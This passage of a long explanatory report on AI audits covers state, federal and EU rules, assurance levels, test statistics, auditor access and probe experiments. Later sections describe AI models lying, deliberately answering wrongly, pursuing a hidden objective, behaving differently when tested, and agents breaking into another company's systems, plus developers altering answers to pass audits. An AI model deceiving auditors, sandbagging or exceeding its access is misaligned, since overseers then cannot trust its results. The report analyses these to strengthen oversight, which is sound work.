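If the agency or the attorney general asks to see the audit report, the Act also gives them access "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, but the audit provisions don't explain how. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for those grounds might be in the redacted text.

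A developer that doesn't have an audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer by definition has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but the attorney general would know what to investigate if a material deviation were published.

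### California and Virginia regulate the auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 into law on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 is Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It concerns "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would assess AI systems. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for these bodies, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group whose staff testified on the California bills and suggested wording for the Illinois one.

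In July, an analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), still gave its subject as a "California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the heading "Independent verification organizations" instead. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments. That is reasonable if "framework" means a process for writing standards, but auditors cannot apply those standards until the working groups have written them.

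CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition says nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. This requirement needs a narrow definition of "audit", because journalists and academics also use the word for work no company hired them to do. If they had to register before publishing a test of a chatbot, the law would discourage some of the most independent checks available.

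Illinois requires audits but has no accepted standards for them and no list of people qualified to carry them out. California is preparing both the standards and the list, but its developers need an auditor only if a customer or another state requires one, or if they have promised to use one. If the Californian working groups finish before 2028, Illinois auditors could adopt their standards as evidence of best practice, though the Illinois law does not oblige them to.

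Virginia has gone the least far. Its law, HB 797, only orders a study. The legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science must investigate how the state could license independent AI auditors, through an existing or new agency, and recommend legislation. Virginia does not currently license AI auditors or require audits, but the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

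### Bills that have not passed

The federal FRONTIER Act would extend yearly audits to the whole country. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a bill much like the Illinois law, under which large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and undergo an annual independent compliance audit. The bill also sets minimum requirements for the framework, which would give auditors a criterion that the company had not written. If those requirements had required more than a meeting, Larkfield's auditor could have reported that the meeting was not an adequate safeguard.

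Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news publication Transformer, reports that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. A compliance audit under such a bill would again depend heavily on what each company had promised.

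The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and not yet a bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as federal examiners work on site at the largest American banks. Transformer reports that it has one Republican backer. The evaluators would be closer to inspectors than to third-party auditors, because the company would not choose them and they could watch a model during training instead of reading about it a year later. However, the government would have to compete with the same companies for staff, and most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

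New York's S10373 is a bill as well. The RAISE Act, which New York has passed, does not require an independent audit.

A developer may comply with the Illinois law by complying with a federal law that the state agency has designated. The agency may designate a federal law only if, among other things, that law requires third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a law based on disclosure alone would not qualify. Congress could still expressly override the state law, but Transformer reports that none of the major proposals would override stronger state laws. Duball wrote in September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

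### The EU can evaluate a model itself

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on an auditor hired by the developer. The Office may do so when the documents it has requested are not enough to establish whether the developer complies with the Act. It may also investigate a model's systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the panel of independent scientists that advises it. In both cases it must first consult the board that represents the EU's member states.

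The Office would usually begin by asking for documents, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. This would normally be black-box access. The Commission can also demand access by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which could allow a much deeper examination. It may appoint outside experts to do the work if they are independent of AI developers.

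A developer that refuses access risks the same fine as for other breaches of the Act. Afterwards, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, whereas an Illinois auditor can only recommend improvements.

Suppose Larkfield offers its model in the EU and sends the AI Office its virology scores. If the Office doubted that multiple-choice questions measure the danger, it could ask biologists to design a harder test and run it on the model. The Office would then be checking whether Larkfield's assessment was adequate as well as whether Larkfield had done what it promised.

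Unlike a yearly audit, an evaluation under Article 92 happens only if the AI Office chooses to conduct one, so a developer could go years without being evaluated. The article doesn't require the Office to publish its results either. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how often the Office will evaluate models or how much access it will demand. The prospect of an evaluation may still make developers more careful about what they write in their documents.

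### The White House accord

American developers may have external auditors well before Illinois requires them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a two-page accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

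The accord commits companies to four "layers" of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including whether the models break into computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor will check it independently. A committee of independent board members will receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

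According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a company is to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls "are operating as intended". This wording leaves companies a good deal of freedom, because each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If Larkfield has an alarm meant to alert staff when a model tries to reach the internet, the auditor can test whether the alarm goes off. But if Larkfield never planned to monitor what its model does on employees' laptops, the auditor has no control to test and so no failure to report.

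The words "or evaluator" also matter, because an evaluator could provide useful evidence without conducting an audit. For example, it could measure how often a model tries to break out of a test environment and hand over the figures without judging them against any criterion.

The accord gave no dates. On 3 December 2026, the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

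| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team for monitoring the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members to review compliance |

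The companies' promises remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, a company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. The board committee could meet in January to review compliance without any findings from the auditor, who might have started only a few weeks earlier.

The December statement also describes the auditor's job differently. According to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to bring in an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", and the same phrase covers the internal team. In the September text, the company monitors its models and the auditor checks the monitoring. An auditor who took over part of the monitoring would later be checking their own work. The White House may have compressed two tasks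 into one phrase, but the contracts will need to be clearer.

Nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a public promise might carry some legal weight. But Duball points out that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of the technology.

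None of the four layers provides for publication. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the December list requires companies to hire an auditor but not to name it. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell on 1 January whether all six companies have kept the promise.

The accord still has some value because it brings in external auditors a year before the Illinois duty starts, which could give companies and auditors practice before a public report is due. It also anticipates that governments may later write the four layers into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start" when speaking to reporters.

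### What each assurance level would take

Hiring an external auditor could mean anything from a few weeks of testing a chatbot to years of work inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels that help distinguish such audits. The levels rank audits by how much a reader can rely on the conclusion, and in particular by how much dishonesty the auditor could detect.

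Suppose Larkfield runs its virology test five times and reports only the lowest score. An AAL-1 auditor can query the model and read some internal documents. If Larkfield selects the documents, the auditor will probably never see the other four scores. An AAL-1 audit can catch honest mistakes and confirm that a company's account is plausible, but it depends on the company's good faith.

At AAL-2, the auditor also reads records of decisions and interviews staff. An auditor who talks to the people who ran Larkfield's five tests and chose which to report, then compares their answers with the records, has a fair chance of discovering that some tests went unreported. But the auditor could still miss a stronger model that Larkfield had trained secretly on rented computers, because nobody would mention it and it wouldn't appear in the audit's records.

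An AAL-3 auditor could look for that model, because this level includes authority to examine any system or decision. The auditor might compare the computing power that Larkfield paid for with the training runs it disclosed, and ask what the rest was for. This comparison would fail if Larkfield had tampered with the systems that record its computing.

AAL-4 is meant to withstand even that, through continuous monitoring, short-notice inspections and logs that reveal any alteration. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as international agreements, in which each side must be able to rule out serious cheating by the other.

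They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-2 was possible when they wrote, but nobody was doing it. The two higher levels are out of reach for now, partly because of cost. An auditor with lasting access to a leading developer's model weights would also become an attractive target for thieves, and tools for verifying all of a company's computing are still at an early stage.

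### Where Illinois and the accord fall on the scale

Neither the Illinois law nor the accord refers to these levels, and both leave out details that would determine a level.

| | Access to models | Internal evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box, several versions | Some documents | Weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box | Decision records, staff interviews | Months at least |
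| Illinois audit | Not mentioned | All materials reasonably necessary | Once a year, length not set |
| White House accord | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not set |

The Illinois audit seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The auditor's right to documents is as broad as AAL-2 needs, and assessing internal controls properly should involve decision records and interviews. But the law guarantees less access to models than AAL-1 does. It is well short of AAL-3 because it gives the auditor no express authority to search for systems that the developer hasn't mentioned.

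A determined auditor could probably bring an Illinois audit up to AAL-2 on compliance alone. The Act's reference to generally accepted auditing standards would help, because an accountant who could not get enough evidence would have to say so or decline to give an opinion. But the Act doesn't specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. A developer that preferred a cheaper audit could look for a firm willing to give only limited assurance, and readers would have to infer this from the description of the methods. Even a thorough audit would give AAL-2 confidence only that the developer had followed its own framework, while Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge the company against standards it did not write.

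The accord's text does not guarantee even AAL-1. A company could meet its terms by giving an evaluator two weeks with a finished chatbot and no internal documents. It could also meet them by hiring a firm for a year, giving it grey-box access and letting it interview anyone. That would be an AAL-2 audit and, as far as Brundage and colleagues knew in January, better than anything a frontier developer had yet undergone. The contracts that companies sign by 31 December will determine which kind of audit they get, and companies do not have to publish them.

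## What tests can establish: sample size, access and computing power

An auditor's contract usually limits how many questions they can ask a model, what else they can examine and how long they can work. These limits determine how much a result can prove. With too few cases, an auditor can't tell a biased hiring tool from a fair one. An auditor who sees only a chatbot's answers may miss an ability that a more skilful user would find.

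### Sampling error in a bias audit

The hiring tool in the earlier example advanced 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two selection rates, is 0.10. That figure is exact for those 400 people. But a regulator usually wants to know how the tool treats applicants in general, and a different 400 people would have produced a somewhat different gap.

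Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error. For the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the formula is:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here it gives √(0.25/200 + 0.24/200), or about 0.0495. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, which gives 0.10 ± 0.097. If the auditor repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The tool might therefore favour men by almost 20 percentage points, or hardly at all. For the impact ratio, the same data give an interval from about 0.64 to just under 1, which is too wide to tell whether the tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule in the long run. New York's published summaries don't have to include an interval, but a reader can calculate one from the numbers of applicants and the rates.

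Quadrupling the number of people only halves the margin of error. With 800 men and 800 women, the interval would be 0.10 ± 0.05. Narrowing it to ± 0.01 would take almost 19,000 people in each group.

Gaps are much harder to measure for small subgroups, because the smaller group contributes most of the error. If the tool advanced 100 of 200 men and 8 of only 20 women, the gap would still be 0.10, but the interval would be ± 0.23, so the auditor couldn't tell which group the tool favoured. Adding a million more men would only narrow the interval to ± 0.21. The auditor needs more people from the small group, and if that group makes up 2% of applicants, finding 200 of them takes about 10,000 applicants.

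Checking more subgroups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons of groups that the tool treats identically, and each has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An auditor who finds a significant difference in one of many comparisons should test that group again on new data before concluding that the tool treats it differently.

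### The rule of three

Safety tests often find no failures at all, and a formula based on the measured rate then gives a misleading error of zero. Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

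Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the chatbot could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

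Drug companies face the same problem when a side effect never appears in a clinical trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require them to use this rule to set an upper limit on the risk, and the rule also works for subgroups such as one sex or age group. If only 60 of the 3,000 chatbot tests were in Swahili, the limit for Swahili speakers would be 3/60, or 5%. The true rate may be far lower, because 5% is an upper limit rather than an estimate.

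The tests must also be independent, which is hard to arrange with language models. They choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer in one test and a dangerous one in the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated fixed prompts and found failures in every model it tested. About 5.5% of responses failed even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that should make answers least random. A single test is weak evidence that a prompt is safe, because a prompt that produces a bad answer 5% of the time will pass 19 times out of 20.

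Repeating each prompt solves that problem, but an audit still needs a variety of prompts. Running 30 prompts a hundred times each produces 3,000 answers but tests only 30 questions, so an auditor who used 3,000 as the sample size in the rule of three would be far too confident.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses from each model to 90 prompts, then multiplied the failure rate by the expected number of uses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Over a million such prompts, counting gibberish as a failure would add 61,000 failures to GPT-OSS's total and hardly any to Gemma's. These were stress-test prompts, so neither rate is a good guide to how often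 the models fail in ordinary conversations.

### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three applies only to uses that resemble the test. Suppose a chatbot never fails in short conversations but fails in 1% of very long ones. An auditor who runs 3,000 short conversations will find no failures and report an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. That limit is correct for short conversations, but if a fifth of real conversations are very long, the true overall rate is 0.2%.

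Vadlamani and colleagues explain why such differences arise after release. The data a system receives can change, and people adapt to its answers and find uses that nobody planned. Their example of an unintended use is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. They propose that auditors keep monitoring systems after release and estimate the risk that each one is breaking a stated limit. This would catch some of the changes that a single test would miss. However, the auditor may wait a long time to learn whether an answer was right, or never find out.

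People who want a model to fail don't choose their questions at random. Even if each attempt to get dangerous instructions had a 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also learn from each attempt and share what works. An average failure rate helps estimate how often ordinary users will meet a problem, but it greatly understates what a determined attacker can achieve.

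### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, found that its model answered 168 of 200 virology questions correctly. The model can therefore score at least 84% on that test, but it may be able to do better. A user might tell it to reason step by step, let it search the scientific literature or have it check its answers several times. Someone with the weights could train it further on virology. Any of these might raise the score above Larkfield's 90% threshold.

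Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. If a model fails all 3,000 tasks an auditor gives it, the rule of three puts an upper limit on how often it would succeed when asked in the same way. That limit is of little use if the auditor asked badly, because the model might succeed more often when asked better.

AI researchers call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". Much of it involves scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that scaffolding can significantly change performance even when the model stays the same. Good elicitation takes time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, far less than the 20 business days in the EU code. Charnock and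 colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolding or rerun tests that went wrong. But longer access may delay a release, and the company may change the model so much during that time that the released version differs from the one tested.

Refusals can also hide an ability. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be able to explain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which researchers removed almost all of a language model's safety measures by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a few harmful examples. The hidden ability therefore matters most if the company publishes the model's weights, lets customers fine-tune the model or has the weights stolen. A company can help evaluators by lending them a "helpful-only"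 version, which was never trained to refuse.

A high score can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have memorized the answers if the test questions were in its training data. Larkfield's 84% is a lower bound only on the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, not on its ability to give practical help in a laboratory. More time and information also help evaluators avoid overestimates. Still, a test usually gives better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't, so an auditor who reports that a model "cannot" help with a weapon should say how hard the auditors tried to make it do so.

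### What each kind of access adds

Auditors often want more than an AI system's answers. The table below lists techniques that Casper et al. and Charnock et al. describe, and the staff interviews that Brundage et al. recommend.

| Access to | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Measure selection rates, scores and refusals; write attacks by hand | Rare failures; whether the model or a separate filter refused |
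| Probabilities | See how likely the model was to choose each word | Why it preferred that word |
| Activations | Look for signs of what the model represents internally, such as whether a statement is true | Whether those signs mean the same thing in other settings |
| Weights, with permission to change them | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures; fine-tune the model to reveal dormant abilities | Where a fault came from |
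| Training data | Find harmful or biased material; check whether the model has seen the test questions | What the company did about the problems it knew of |
| Documents and code | See which tests the company ran and how it chose its safeguards | Anything the company didn't write down |
| Staff | Ask why the company made a decision and what its records omit | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

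Seeing a model's output probabilities can save an auditor many queries. Suppose a chatbot that answers only "yes" or "no" would say "no" to a certain question 0.1% of the time. An auditor who sees only its answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "no", but one who sees the probabilities needs a single query. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can express the same dangerous idea in a vast number of ways.

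Activations, the model's internal numbers, can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who sees only the chatbot's answers can collect examples in which it didn't do so. With the activations, the auditor can train a small program to tell from them whether the user has claimed to be a liberal or a conservative. If no such program succeeds, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that information. But one program's failure may only mean that the auditor needs a better program.

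An auditor with access to a model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output. A computer can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. The inputs it finds often look like nonsense that no human tester would think to type. Outsiders without the weights can sometimes develop an attack on a model with public weights and then use it on a private one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on models with public weights.

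Training data and documents help auditors choose better tests. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked. If a company's records show that it tested a model thoroughly in English, an auditor with limited time can concentrate on other languages. Access to the code also saves time, since developers may spend weeks finding settings that make fine-tuning work. A company may instead offer only a yes-or-no statement about its own results, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal ones.

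Labels such as "grey-box access" are not precise enough for a contract. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning only under deeper access. A company's promise of "grey-box access" therefore leaves unclear whether the auditor may fine-tune the model.

### The case against relying on black-box access

As of January 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI systems generally had black-box access and a few documents, as far as the public knew. Casper and colleagues argued that month that this was insufficient for a rigorous audit. A language model can receive so many different inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter, and their guesses affect the result. They can't separate the model from its filters, so they may attribute cautious behavior to the model when a filter produced it. They also can't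 rely on the model's explanations, because language models often explain their answers in ways that don't match how they produced them.

The main argument was that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave on untried inputs. Understanding the model's internal computation could in principle support a broader conclusion, but Casper and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had managed this thoroughly only for simple tasks. White-box access therefore did not provide guarantees about large models either, though it gave auditors better ways to look for faults. Casper and colleagues therefore also asked auditors to state what access they had, so that readers could judge the result.

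*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can use the same black-box method on any model without knowing how it works, and can test situations that haven't yet occurred. Querying a system also shows how it behaves in practice, if it behaves the same way for auditors as for everyone else. The two papers mostly agree. Auditors may need to study the weights and documents to learn what the model is able to do, and the finished product to learn how it affects its users.

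Companies resist deeper access because they fear losing trade secrets and weakening their security. In 2021, when lobbying the European Union on an early draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. The claim is too broad, because auditors can learn things from source code that they can't learn from outputs.

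The security concerns have more substance. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. A stolen helpful-only model could assist criminals, and notes on getting past a company's filters would help anyone who obtained them. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

Auditors can reduce these risks by running white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or by developing a test on a mock version of the model and sending it to the company to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they can sign a confidentiality agreement and work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues cite the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities.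 They add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. The company must still assign staff to supervise the auditors, and a flexible interface might reveal enough for someone to reconstruct part of the model, but these problems are better reasons to control access than to refuse it.

Auditors' access can still be very narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

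### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Comparisons of black-box and white-box audits usually consider only the level of access. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gained from deeper access, more data and more computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied the three resources together and ran each combination 64 times.

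A neural network calculates in layers, and those between its input and output are called hidden layers. The researchers first gave the probe only the model's final answer. They then added the raw score or probabilities behind it, followed by the activations of one hidden layer at a time, working backwards from the output. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of adjustable weights in the probe.

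| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's task | Estimate the gap between two groups' average decisions | Tell whether a developer reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different one | Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral (24 billion weights), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion), Qwen (72 billion) |
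| Deepest access | Three hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Six of the hidden layers |
| Amount of data | Between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate | Up to 1,400 queries to each model | Between 100 and 3,000 conversations with each model |
| Weights in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

For the fairness task, the researchers invented the data and trained classifiers, models that make yes-or-no decisions, to have a wide range of gaps. With a probe of at least 10,000 weights, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These differences are substantial, since an error of 0.10 is as large as the whole gap between men and women in the hiring example.

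Data mattered most because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The outputs already contain what the auditor needs, so the main limit is sampling error. The benefit from larger probes is less relevant to real audits, because the probe had to learn how to estimate a gap. A human auditor can subtract one group's selection rate from the other's with almost no computing power. If the finding about data holds for hiring tools, New York's auditors would gain more from complete records on more applicants than from access to the vendor's weights.

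In the manipulation task, the developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that led to the opposite decision. For instance, a bank whose model rejected an applicant might report the acceptance it gave to a similar applicant. The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

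A probe given only the model's decision scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the model's raw score raised this by 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, which left many cases in doubt. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and enlarging the probe rarely helped unless it was very small.

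Access mattered here because anyone can swap a "no" for a plausible "yes", and the answer alone doesn't reveal which applicant it came from. The model's early layers still carry traces of the input it actually processed, which may not match the query the auditor sent. Detection also depends on how the substitutes are chosen. In a separate trial, the researchers chose each substitute for its similarity to the query and ignored the model's confidence about it, and the probe detected the manipulation almost perfectly from the raw score. A dishonest developer could also fake the activations, and catching that would require a more sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many responses.

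The lie-detection task used existing language models. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and hidden instructions told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are some of the average scores across the four models:

| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
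|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The probe scored slightly higher with access to one hidden layer and 100 conversations than with no hidden layers and 3,000 conversations. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but 0.08 for Gemma, because the probe had already scored 0.91 on Gemma from the reply text alone, compared with 0.78 on Mistral. A regulator who based access requirements on Gemma might give Mistral's auditors too little access.

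The researchers then tested the probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data. In one, a model denied knowing the answer to a question about weapons that it had answered correctly in a neutral setting. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by deliberately choosing a wrong multiple-choice answer, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data often made these results worse, probably because the probes had learned the details of one kind of lie. An auditor who reported only the 0.99 score would therefore overstate how well the probes detect lies in general.

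### What small classifiers cannot show

Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together. For some audits, a company that won't reveal a model's internals could offer more queries instead. That is sensible for a fairness audit, but it would have failed in the manipulation task, where no number of queries made up for seeing only the decision.

The numerical results won't apply to frontier models. Each small classifier took five inputs, made one yes-or-no decision and had 865 weights, fewer than many of the probes used to audit it. A frontier model writes text, uses tools and has billions of weights. Its layers may not preserve information about the input in the same way, and a single score can't describe everything it does. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't represent every audit task. The language models were far larger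 than the classifiers, but they underwent only one kind of audit, which used benchmark questions instead of real conversations.

The researchers also had data that real auditors rarely get. For the fairness task, they trained each probe on 1,155 models whose gaps they already knew. For the manipulation task, they had about 1,050 models and labelled examples of honest and manipulated responses. An auditor of a frontier developer has a few models and usually no confirmed cases of that developer cheating. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores aren't an upper limit on what auditors can do.

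None of the tasks measured a dangerous ability, so the experiment doesn't weaken the case for letting auditors fine-tune a model to test whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In all three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. Finding a problem that nobody has named is harder. In 2025 Marks and colleagues studied this with an auditing game in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective, a goal that the model pursues without openly stating it. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team with only black-box access did not.

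This result supports the argument Casper and colleagues made a year earlier, and it comes from a language model instead of a tiny classifier. But it was one game with one model, and skill or luck could also have affected which team succeeded. The comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful team had both. If the decisive clue was in the training data, an auditor with full access to the weights but not the data might have failed too.

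## When the company or the model behaves differently under audit

The tests described so far assume that the auditor sees the same behaviour as everyone else. That assumption can fail in three ways. A company may alter the answers it gives the auditor. It may answer honestly, but with a model it picked from many equally accurate ones because the results suited it. Or the company may do nothing wrong, but the model may respond differently because it detects that it is being tested. Asking more questions doesn't solve any of these problems, and they need different remedies.

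### How Meta cleaned up the searches that regulators used

In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about the number of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. They judged Meta's progress partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on both services. According to internal Meta documents reviewed by Reuters (republished in Carrier Management, 2025), staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" by journalists, investigators and regulators. A few months later, staff were finding fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, and then none for four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the rule Meta had feared, which would have required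 it to verify every advertiser's identity.

Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, says that the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. The deletions protected people who would otherwise have seen those ads, but they also made the searches a poor guide to the scam ads that remained. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads, and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes only 5% of the scam ads, but the same searches would then find none, which would suggest that all of them were gone.

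The documents show that Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and Europe, though the searches weren't a formal audit and Meta didn't falsify an answer. Regulators can protect themselves by changing their search terms unpredictably or by drawing ads at random from the whole database. They can also stop relying on the company's search tool. Taiwan, for example, has built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform.

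### Two changed answers out of 400

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) use the Meta case in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* to introduce the question of how many answers a company would have to change to pass a fairness audit. In their set-up, the auditor sends the company a list of people, receives a yes or no for each, and calculates the demographic parity gap. The company fails if the gap is above a set limit. It knows which queries come from the auditor and can change those answers without altering the model its customers use.

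One changed answer moves a group's selection rate by 1 divided by the size of the group, so a change has the most effect in the smaller group. To pass, the company must change at least this many answers, rounded up:

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

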